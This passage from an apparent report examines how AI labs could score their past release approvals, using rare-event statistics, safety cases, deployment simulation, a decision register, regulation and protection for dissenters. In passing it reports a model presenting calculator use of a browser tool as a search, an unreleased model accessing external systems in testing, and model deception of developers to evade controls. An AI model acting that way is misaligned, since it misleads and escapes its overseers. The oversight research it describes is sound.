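Each event also raises the number of calls needed to show that the rate is low. Bounding the rate at 2% takes 149 calls with no events, 236 with one and 313 with two. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found the same sensitivity when they modelled software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars. If a lab fixes the fault behind an event, the event still has to stay on the approvers' record, because they let the original fault through. Restarting the count from zero may be reasonable for judging the repaired product, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections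 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that it can look like the conservative choice.

A lab might also want to know which kinds of approval go wrong, such as those made close to a launch date. For this, the number of approvals that went wrong matters much more than the total number of approvals. In simulations for *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025), adding cases in which the event being studied did not occur did not help statistical tests detect a real connection.

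### Telling two approvers apart

Suppose the true rate is 10%. One approver writes 2% on every file and another writes 10%. When no event follows, the first approver's Brier penalty is lower by 0.0096 (0.10² − 0.02²). When an event follows, the second approver's penalty is lower by 0.1504 (0.98² − 0.90²). On average, the second approver gains

0.1 × 0.1504 − 0.9 × 0.0096 = 0.0064 per call

The gap jumps around a lot from call to call, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) × 0.16, or 0.048. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in an average, is 0.048/√n. A common test asks for a gap of two standard errors, and the expected gap reaches that size when

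n = (2 × 0.048 / 0.0064)² = 225

Even with 225 calls, the observed gap would pass the test only about half the time. The lab would need about 450 calls for the gap to pass 80% of the time.

After 40 calls, the approver who writes 10% has the better score only if at least three events have occurred, which happens 78% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, the lab would rank this approver, whose estimate is exactly right, below the one who understates the risk by a factor of five.

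Rarer events require many more calls. If one approver always writes the true rate, p, and another always writes q, the same steps give n = 16p(1 − p)/(p − q)². With a true rate of 1% and a rival who writes 0.2%, that is 2,475 calls. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines a similar case, comparing a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large over 10,000 forecasts. When the higher figure was correct, 79% of the time the Brier score couldn't identify the better forecast.

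The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, punishes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who writes 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs. *The problem with the Brier score* points out that under the Brier score, a forecast of 0% does better on average than one of 25% when the true rate is 10%. With the logarithmic score, the two approvers would need about 146 calls instead of 225. But after 40 calls the same approver would win under both scores, because when each approver always writes the same number, either score depends only on how many events there were.

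### What breaks the arithmetic

These calculations assume that the lab notices every event, that the calls are independent and that each model does not change after approval. In the table, each row after the first drops one of these assumptions for the lab that saw no events in 40 calls.

| Situation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 7.2% |
| The lab detects half of all events | 14% |
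| The approved version runs for only four months of the year | 20% |
| The 40 models come in eight families of five, and each family fails together or not at all | 31% |

A lab can correct for missed events by dividing the bound by the share of events it detects. If it detected one in ten, roughly the share of harmful drug reactions that reach the FDA's voluntary system, the bound would be 72%. Without an estimate of that share, the lab has no bound. It could estimate the share by planting harmless imitation incidents in its own logs and counting how many its staff report.

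A lab can observe outcomes only for the models it approved. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied this difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Suppose a lab considered 50 models, released 40 and blocked ten, and one of the 40 had an event. The lab can easily check a stricter rule that would have blocked five of the 40, because it knows what those five did. For a looser rule that would have released five of the blocked models, it can only work out a range of between one and six events in 45 releases, or 2% to 13%.

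*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in loans, where nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues' partial solution requires many decision-makers, some more lenient than others, so a lab with one panel can't use it. However, D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can measure the difference in accuracy between two human review procedures, even though the outcomes of refused cases stay unknown. A lab could try this with small, frequent decisions, such as which customers get access to a restricted feature. The analysis is harder if approvers relied on something not recorded in the file, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also discusses.

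**Dependence between cases.** A lab often builds its next model from the last one and gives both the same filters, so the outcomes of the two calls are likely to be correlated. If every pair of calls has a correlation of ρ, n calls give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces 40 calls to about eight. Correlation also makes a cluster of events weaker evidence against the panel. If the 40 calls cover eight groups of five models, and the models in each group share every fault, a panel that correctly estimates a 2% risk for each model will see three or more events 15% of the time, instead of 4.6%.

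Nobody has measured this correlation for safety events. Research on ordinary mistakes suggests it could be substantial, even between companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of the questions may have been in the training data. A regulator who pooled the approvals of three companies would therefore have less than three times as much evidence as one company's approvals provide.

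A perfect record can be particularly ambiguous. Salako and Zhao found situations in which an assessor is less confident after a run without failures than after a run with a few. Isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters, and without that evidence the assessor can't rule out everything failing at once.

If a lab installs a better filter in the fourth month after approval, a year without incidents may be due more to the staff who installed it than to the people who approved the old one. To score the original decision, the lab would have to count only the months before the change.

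Suppose the risk rose steadily with capability, from 0.5% for the lab's oldest model to 5% for its newest. The lab would still have a one in three chance of seeing no events in 40 decisions, and that record would look reassuring even though the next model would be more dangerous than any before it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related concern about how long an approval stays valid. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In its case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers objected that developers are working to increase some of those abilities because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

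### How much confidence a safety case can carry

Since outcomes are so scarce, a lab might instead quantify its confidence in the argument for approval. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using part of a safety case about cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could justify such figures, especially for claims about the future, and a full case has many more components. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion might ease the problem, provided they don't share a weakness.

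They compare confidence in a safety case to a weather forecaster's track record. If it has been sunny on 19 of every 20 days that the forecaster called sunny, people can be 95% confident in the next such forecast. The comparison is good, but it raises the problem of sample size again. To support 99.3% confidence by track record alone, a lab would need about 430 comparable claims, all of them true.

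Barrett and colleagues also propose having AI models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models' estimates may not be independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The researchers estimated the figure for ten different models at about 2.2.

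### Substitutes for rare outcomes

A lab can learn faster by scoring something that happens more often than disasters do.

**Random audits** can find false premises. If four of the lab's 40 calls rest on one, an audit of ten files chosen at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and the fault it exposes may affect other files too. A clean audit is weak reassurance, since it would miss all four 30% of the time. Thorough audits also take a lot of work. The outside review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, so ten like it would occupy one person for more than three years. Checking a single premise against the logs should be far quicker.

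Re-testing old models with new methods gives a result for every model the lab has kept, including those it blocked, so it is one of the few ways to fill the gap left by selective observation. But if one new technique raises the estimates for all 40 models, the lab has made one discovery about its old tests and shouldn't count it as 40 independent errors by its approvers.

Safeguards are easier to test in bulk than approvals. Engineers use the formula behind the 7.2% bound to plan tests of equipment that must not fail, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the approach to software that sorts inputs into two classes, such as a filter. The lab would need centuries to make 30,000 approvals, but it can automate 30,000 attempts to get past a filter. If none succeeds, the failure rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 in 10,000. The test doesn't cover new kinds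 of attempt that an attacker might invent.

Even large tests use far fewer queries than a model receives in public use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, then extrapolated from the queries with the highest probabilities. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An approver could use such a forecast before release and check it afterwards.

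**Test cases with known answers** let the lab choose how common faults are. It could plant faults in realistic approval files and count how many each approver catches. With about 32 planted faults per approver, the lab would have an 80% chance of distinguishing an approver who catches 90% from one who catches 60%. This would take a few weeks, whereas distinguishing the two approvers who wrote 2% and 10% would take 450 real calls. The main weakness is that designers can plant only faults they have thought of. Approvers who know a file may be a test might also read it more suspiciously than usual, as radiologists did when re-reading scans.

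Reviewers can also test an assumption against past events whose outcomes are known, without waiting for an AI incident. DeepMind's safety case relied on the assumption that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found counterexamples, including a faulty software release in 2012 that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing approvers on the case they are deciding. An approver would have to explain the argument for release, predict how the system will behave, and say what would change the decision. This could reveal that someone had signed a document without understanding it, which is a growing danger if AI writes the document. The researchers designed such tests but haven't tried them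 on real approvers.

Short-term forecasts come closest to the conditions that let weather forecasters learn. For each approval, the lab could ask the approver to estimate the chance that someone will find a serious safeguard failure within 90 days. If the true rate is 20%, it takes about 114 independent forecasts to distinguish an approver who writes 20% from one who writes 5%, using the two-standard-error test. The lab could ask ten such questions about each of its 40 models, each on a different safeguard. If answers about the same model have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 forecasts would provide as much information as about 143 independent ones, more than the 114 needed.

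Whether anyone finds a failure depends partly on how hard people look. An approver could score well by forecasting few failures and then discouraging the search, so someone else has to set the testing plan and define what counts as a serious failure in advance. Analysts could also use the failures for near-miss modelling, within that method's limits for AI. As with other short-range forecasts, an approver who forecasts these failures well may not forecast catastrophes well.

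OpenAI already makes forecasts of this kind for its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how the company's researchers take past conversations with users and have a new model write the replies. They count each type of misbehaviour, treat the count as a prediction, and measure the same thing in real traffic after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use. OpenAI says the method has already informed release decisions.

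OpenAI's typical prediction of how often a model would misbehave after release was off by a factor of 1.5, and its worst by about ten, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a million conversations contain about 100 cases, so OpenAI can detect errors of this size soon after release. The simulation clearly beat simpler methods when a type of misbehaviour became much more or less common, but the results across all types were mixed.

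These are mostly small faults. For example, the researchers discovered that GPT-5.1 habitually used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI uses the same procedure for the before and after counts, so a type of misbehaviour that the procedure can't recognise will be missing from both, and the prediction will look accurate. People reading a random sample of the conversations might find it.

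## What a lab would have to record, and who would be scored

Few approvals of serious risks leave as good a record as OpenAI's forecasts of small faults. Fields that review their own decisions keep very different records, and what each field can learn depends largely on what it records.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Decisions | Wait for an answer | Who judges error | Successes counted? | Individuals scored? | Results published? |
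|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 ratings | 4 | 6 months | Anthropic, with some outside review | Only in part | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | 1 | Days | OpenAI | No | No | In outline |
| Surgical conferences | About 3 cases a month at Michigan | Up to 90 days | Colleagues | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| English breast screening | Over 90,000 in three years at one service | Up to 3 years | Reviewers, prompted by cancer registries | Yes | Rates are per service | Yes |
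| RADPEER | Each old scan a colleague scores | Until the patient's next scan | A colleague | Yes | Yes | Only in studies |
| US drug approvals | About 22 a year | 4.2 years (median, to a first safety event) | The FDA and outside researchers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canadian intelligence | 1,514 scored forecasts | Often months | Two experts from outside the division | Yes | Not routinely | In studies |
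| Good Judgment Project | Over 150,000 forecasts | Often months | The organisers | Yes | Yes | In studies |
| Credit ratings (S&P) | 6,815 rated companies | 1 to 15 years | The agency, using a published definition | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear precursors | 165 event reports in 2024 | About a year | The regulator | As reactor-years | No | Yes |

A field can work out an error rate only if it counts successes as well as failures. RADPEER counted both but still understated errors, because it relied on colleagues to criticise each other. Reviews in breast screening and credit rating start from a diagnosis or a missed payment, which comes to light even if nobody wants to criticise a colleague.

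Only the radiologists and the tournament forecasters routinely got individual scores, and both groups made many small judgments that were easy to score. Nobody in these fields ranks individual drug reviewers or credit analysts by how their decisions turned out.

An AI lab makes about as few major decisions as a drug regulator, but usually judges its own errors, as a surgical department does. Research on AI risk has paid little attention to this kind of record-keeping. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list unsolved problems at every stage from planning to mitigation, but leave out monitoring and review, and recording and reporting, to keep the project manageable.

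### A decision register

A lab could start with a register that has one entry for each approval, written before the release. The right-hand column below is an invented entry for an accounting agent that can edit and delete its customers' records. The lab approves the agent on 1 March 2027 and calls any risk under 5% "low".

| Field | What to write | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, its instructions, its tools and who can use it | Accounting agent 3.1, for small businesses, able to edit and delete records |
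| Claim | An event that an outsider could recognise | A customer permanently loses 100 or more records because of the agent |
| Probability and time limit | Each approver's own number, written before any discussion, then the panel's | 1%, 2%, 2% and 10%; the panel settles on 2% by 1 March 2028 |
| Facts relied on | Each fact, with its source and a way to check it | The agent will issue about 200 destructive commands in the year; the filter misses 1 in 1,000; backups fail 1 time in 10 |
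| Safeguards assumed | What has to be working, where, and who is responsible for it | The filter runs on all traffic; customers' data is backed up daily |
| Dissent | The dissenter's own words, unedited | "10%. Nobody has tested the filter on our partner's app." |
| Re-review date | A date that doesn't depend on an incident | 1 March 2028 |
| Definition of error | What would make this call wrong | The event happens; a listed fact or safeguard was false on the day; or a better estimate for that day is 5% or more |

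The panel got its 2% by multiplying its own figures. With 200 destructive commands, a filter that misses one in 1,000 and backups that fail one time in ten, the lab should expect 0.02 losses in the year. Anyone who disagrees with the 2% can see which figure to dispute.

The lab should also keep the model itself for re-testing.

### The entry a year later

In March 2028 the lab gives the file to two reviewers who had no part in the approval. The file is one of six, and a records officer has removed the outcomes, the panel's probabilities and the dissent. One reviewer estimates the risk at 4% and the other at 7%. Both note that every filter test in the file used the lab's own app. The records officer saves these answers before showing the reviewers anything else.

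An engineer then checks the listed facts and safeguards against the logs. Nearly all of them hold up, but the filter never ran on the partner's app, which accounted for two of the 200 destructive commands. The corrected sum is

198 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22 expected losses,

which means about a 20% chance of at least one. One percent of the commands carried about nine-tenths of the risk.

Only now do the reviewers learn that no customer lost any records. With a 20% risk, that would happen four times in five.

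| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | No, so no error |
| Was a listed fact or safeguard false? | Yes, the filter didn't cover all traffic |
| Is the better estimate 5% or more? | Yes, about 20% |

Scored on the outcome alone, the panel's 2% forecast does better than the dissenter's 10%, with a Brier penalty of 0.0004 against 0.01. But if the true risk was 20%, the dissenter's forecast was better, because understating the risk adds an average of 0.0324 to the panel's penalty and only 0.01 to the dissenter's.

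The blinded reading helps determine how much to blame the panel. Two reviewers who didn't know about the fault noticed the missing test, so the panel could reasonably have noticed it too. If the file had contained a log that wrongly showed the filter running on the partner's app, most of the blame would belong to whoever produced the log. The reviewers' 4% and 7% are a fairer standard for the panel than 20%, which nobody could have calculated from the file.

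The lab can then search the register for other approvals that assumed the same filter coverage. If it finds seven, it should re-examine them all, but count one fault shared by the eight approvals rather than eight independent mistakes.

Waiting a year to check the filter was a poor choice, because a check after 30 days could have avoided about eleven-twelfths of the unfiltered use. It makes sense to set an early date for checking facts and a later one for outcomes.

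This example is easier than most real ones. Nobody has a trustworthy count of attempts to build a biological weapon, so a probability for that harm would be much closer to a guess. Claims about facts and safeguards would be just as easy to check, however, and a false claim of that kind undid Anthropic's February weapons rating.

### What the rules already require

The most detailed public duties are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code that AI companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

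The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require less. New York amended its act to bring it into line with California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

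| Field | EU code | California and New York | OpenAI's framework and system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Yes, including differences between versions | Release date and intended uses | Yes |
| Claim | Risk scenarios and measurable tiers | Summary of the risk assessment | Whether the model reaches a threshold |
| Probability and time limit | An estimate, but words are enough | No | No |
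| Facts relied on | Yes, with assumptions and test results | Only in summary | Test results |
| Safeguards assumed | Yes, with their limitations | Partly | Yes |
| Dissent | No | No, though California protects some warnings | No |
| Re-review date | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yearly for the framework, not for each rating | When new evidence appears |
| Definition of error | Partly | No | No |
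| Past ratings scored | No | No | No |

None of these requires a company to score its past ratings. The EU code comes closest. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to add a safety margin for the uncertainty of its assessments. The code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" only as an example of this uncertainty and doesn't explain how to measure it, but a company can't know that accuracy without some record of how its earlier assessments turned out.

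The code also requires each company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for release would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the company has to update its report on the model and log what changed and why. A re-review could count an approval as an error if one of these conditions had occurred. In the invented entry, one such condition would be "the filter doesn't cover some traffic".

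Signatories even have to make a forecast that others could score. For each risk with defined tiers, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The EU's AI Office gets these forecasts and, in most cases, the unredacted model reports, so it could compare companies itself, as the European markets regulator already does for credit ratings. But the AI Office may not have enough staff. The experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and wrote that its existing staff constantly face urgent deadlines.

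The American laws mostly cover events that have already caused serious harm. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states define four kinds of incident, of which three involve actual harm and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Anthropic's missing biological filters probably wouldn't have qualified. They would fit better under the EU code, which lists near misses and changes in how well safeguards work among the reasons for another review.

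Both states also require summaries of the catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally, every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. In New York, the regulator must agree to that schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the regulator's rulemaking power under the act as broad, so New York might be able to require something like a register without a new law.

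The EU code requires companies to keep a model's technical documentation for at least ten years after release, and the two states require them to keep for five years anything they redact. But the EU code's security rules allow for companies deleting the model itself, which would rule out re-testing.

OpenAI's framework commits the company to reassessing its safeguards (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*), but mostly when something triggers a review. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says reassessment can happen when new data surfaces. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during testing (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

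OpenAI's system cards already contain some claims that a reviewer could check. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models in that family reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. This low-risk classification is dated and covers specific models, so someone could test the same models again in July 2027 against the 2026 threshold.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Google DeepMind said that it reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. It extended this practice to some large internal deployments. A safety case should contain the claim and the facts behind it, but the announcement doesn't mention scoring old safety cases. As a signatory of the EU code, Google also has to update its model reports.

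### Individuals, panels or methods

Forecasting skill differs between people and tends to last, so a lab might want to know whose forecasts to trust. But a personal score based on major approvals would mostly measure luck and the quality of the files, because it can take hundreds of approvals to tell which of two approvers forecasts better, and an approver usually depends on evidence that other people produced.

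Scoring the panel as a whole at least evaluates the body that had the authority to refuse approval. But a single score hides disagreement within the panel, and after two years it may have none of its original members.

Scoring methods rather than approvers gives a lab more data. If 40 approvals list four facts each, the lab has 160 facts to check. Suppose half came from staff reports and half from direct tests. If 20% of those from staff reports and 5% of those from tests are false, the lab would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the errors are independent. It could then stop relying on staff reports for facts it could test. Scoring methods doesn't put anyone's job at risk, and the results stay useful after the people involved leave. But a lab can't hold a method responsible for a decision, and these scores wouldn't reveal that an approver had ignored a good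 test.

A lab would probably do best to report results by panel and by method, and to give individuals private scores on short-range forecasts. The experiments on accountability support scoring people on accuracy mainly where results arrive regularly.

### How approvers might respond to being scored

An approver who expects blame for a missed danger but not for a false alarm has good reason to write 10% on every file. The Brier score hardly discourages this, because writing 10% when the true chance is 2% adds only 0.0064 to the expected penalty. A lab can discourage it more by also counting false alarms and checking whether an approver gives different files different numbers. It can also separate the forecast from the decision, so that an approver can write 10% and still approve a model whose benefits justify the risk.

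Vague wording is the opposite defence, since nobody can prove it wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. That is a sensible standard for taking precautions, which shouldn't wait for certainty, but it is nearly useless as a forecast because it fits a 2% chance as well as an 80% one. A lab could keep such phrases and require a probability beside them. If it scored every missing probability as 50%, as one check of the Canadian forecasts did, approvers who believed a risk was low would soon start writing numbers.

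Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use terms such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. No one can be scored for a decision if it is unclear who made it.

In credit markets, rating inflation means giving borrowers better grades than they deserve. At an AI lab, it would mean calling increasingly dangerous models "low risk". To detect this, the lab could occasionally slip an old, little-known file into a panel's ordinary work, with the original rating removed. If the panel rates a 2026 model "very low" on the same evidence that the 2026 panel rated "low", the standard has probably loosened.

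Staff turnover makes slow scoring almost useless as an incentive, because approvers may leave before they receive their scores. Turnover interferes less with learning from past decisions, provided the approvers wrote down their reasons at the time. A lab could invite former approvers to comment on a re-review before it becomes final, since they can no longer defend their decisions in meetings.

Lawyers may object most strongly. A written 10% chance of a disaster could become evidence that the company knew about the danger. California and New York both penalise materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty in both states is $1 million for a first violation, and in New York it rises to $3 million for later ones. But both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a dated register would help prove this. The exemption doesn't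 cover a lawsuit by someone the model has harmed. Lawmakers could protect the reviewers' discussion while leaving the underlying facts open to courts, as American law does for surgical conferences. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is already "not an admission of wrongdoing".

The last problem is who decides that an approval was wrong. A lab that picks the files, defines the errors and judges the results can easily produce a good score. Under the EU code, a company can satisfy the rules on responsibility partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. When Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' frameworks, seven scored 0% for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to a chief risk officer. The best marks any company earned on each governance criterion add up to 75%, compared with a median of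 20%, so better arrangements seem feasible.

For a re-review, someone independent of the lab should at least choose the files at random and decide whether the listed events happened. The lab's staff can still explain the technical details. The outsider will sometimes misunderstand those details, so the approvers should be able to reply in writing, but the outsider should still make the decision.

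### Protecting people who disagree

The dissent field works only if people dare to fill it in. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

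The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

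Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them. But if colleagues believe that the researchers lost their jobs over safety, they may keep their doubts to themselves, even if that belief is wrong. This silence would be hard to detect in a register, because a file without dissent looks the same whether everyone agreed or someone was afraid to object.

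California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies cannot punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection doesn't extend to telling an outside evaluator such as METR. It may not cover ordinary disagreement, since an approver who writes 10% when the others write 2% may not be alleging a specific and substantial danger.

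A lab could make dissent safer by requiring everyone to write down a number before the discussion, so that nobody has to volunteer as the dissenter. The board or an outside body could keep a copy of the original numbers so that managers can't edit them later. The lab should also put in writing what staff may tell evaluators and whom to ask when they are unsure. That would protect staff from unfair accusations and give the lab a clearer case against anyone who does break the rules.

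### AI models as re-reviewers

Thorough re-review takes a lot of expert time, so labs will want to use AI models for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on a relevant task, choosing the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

If each pair counts once, 60% is about 55 correct answers, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 26. The 60% was also the best result among the models, which makes luck a more likely explanation. In November, Sarah Wang published a rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The three newer models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, so general progress in AI doesn't seem to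 guarantee progress at this kind of judgment.

Choosing between research proposals resembles one part of re-reviewing an approval, deciding whether the evidence justified the conclusion, and the results are a good reason not to let a model decide that alone. We can infer much less from them about whether a model can check a fact against logs. In the invented case, a model could have listed every route by which customers reached the agent and looked for filter records on each one. It could also search hundreds of old files for the same assumption, and a person could then confirm what it found.

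Before relying on a model for this, a lab can test it with planted faults, as it could test approvers. The test should include correct facts too, because a model that flags everything would catch every planted fault. The lab should also avoid using a model to judge an approval of the same model or a closely related one. That conflict of interest arose when Claude reviewed Anthropic's August report.

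Models have one advantage over human reviewers, who would recognise a famous case such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o even in a blinded file. The outcome couldn't influence a model whose training data ends before that April, provided it had no internet access and the file contained nothing later. Such a model would be weaker than current ones, but the lab could compare its verdict with a newer model's to estimate roughly how much hindsight matters.
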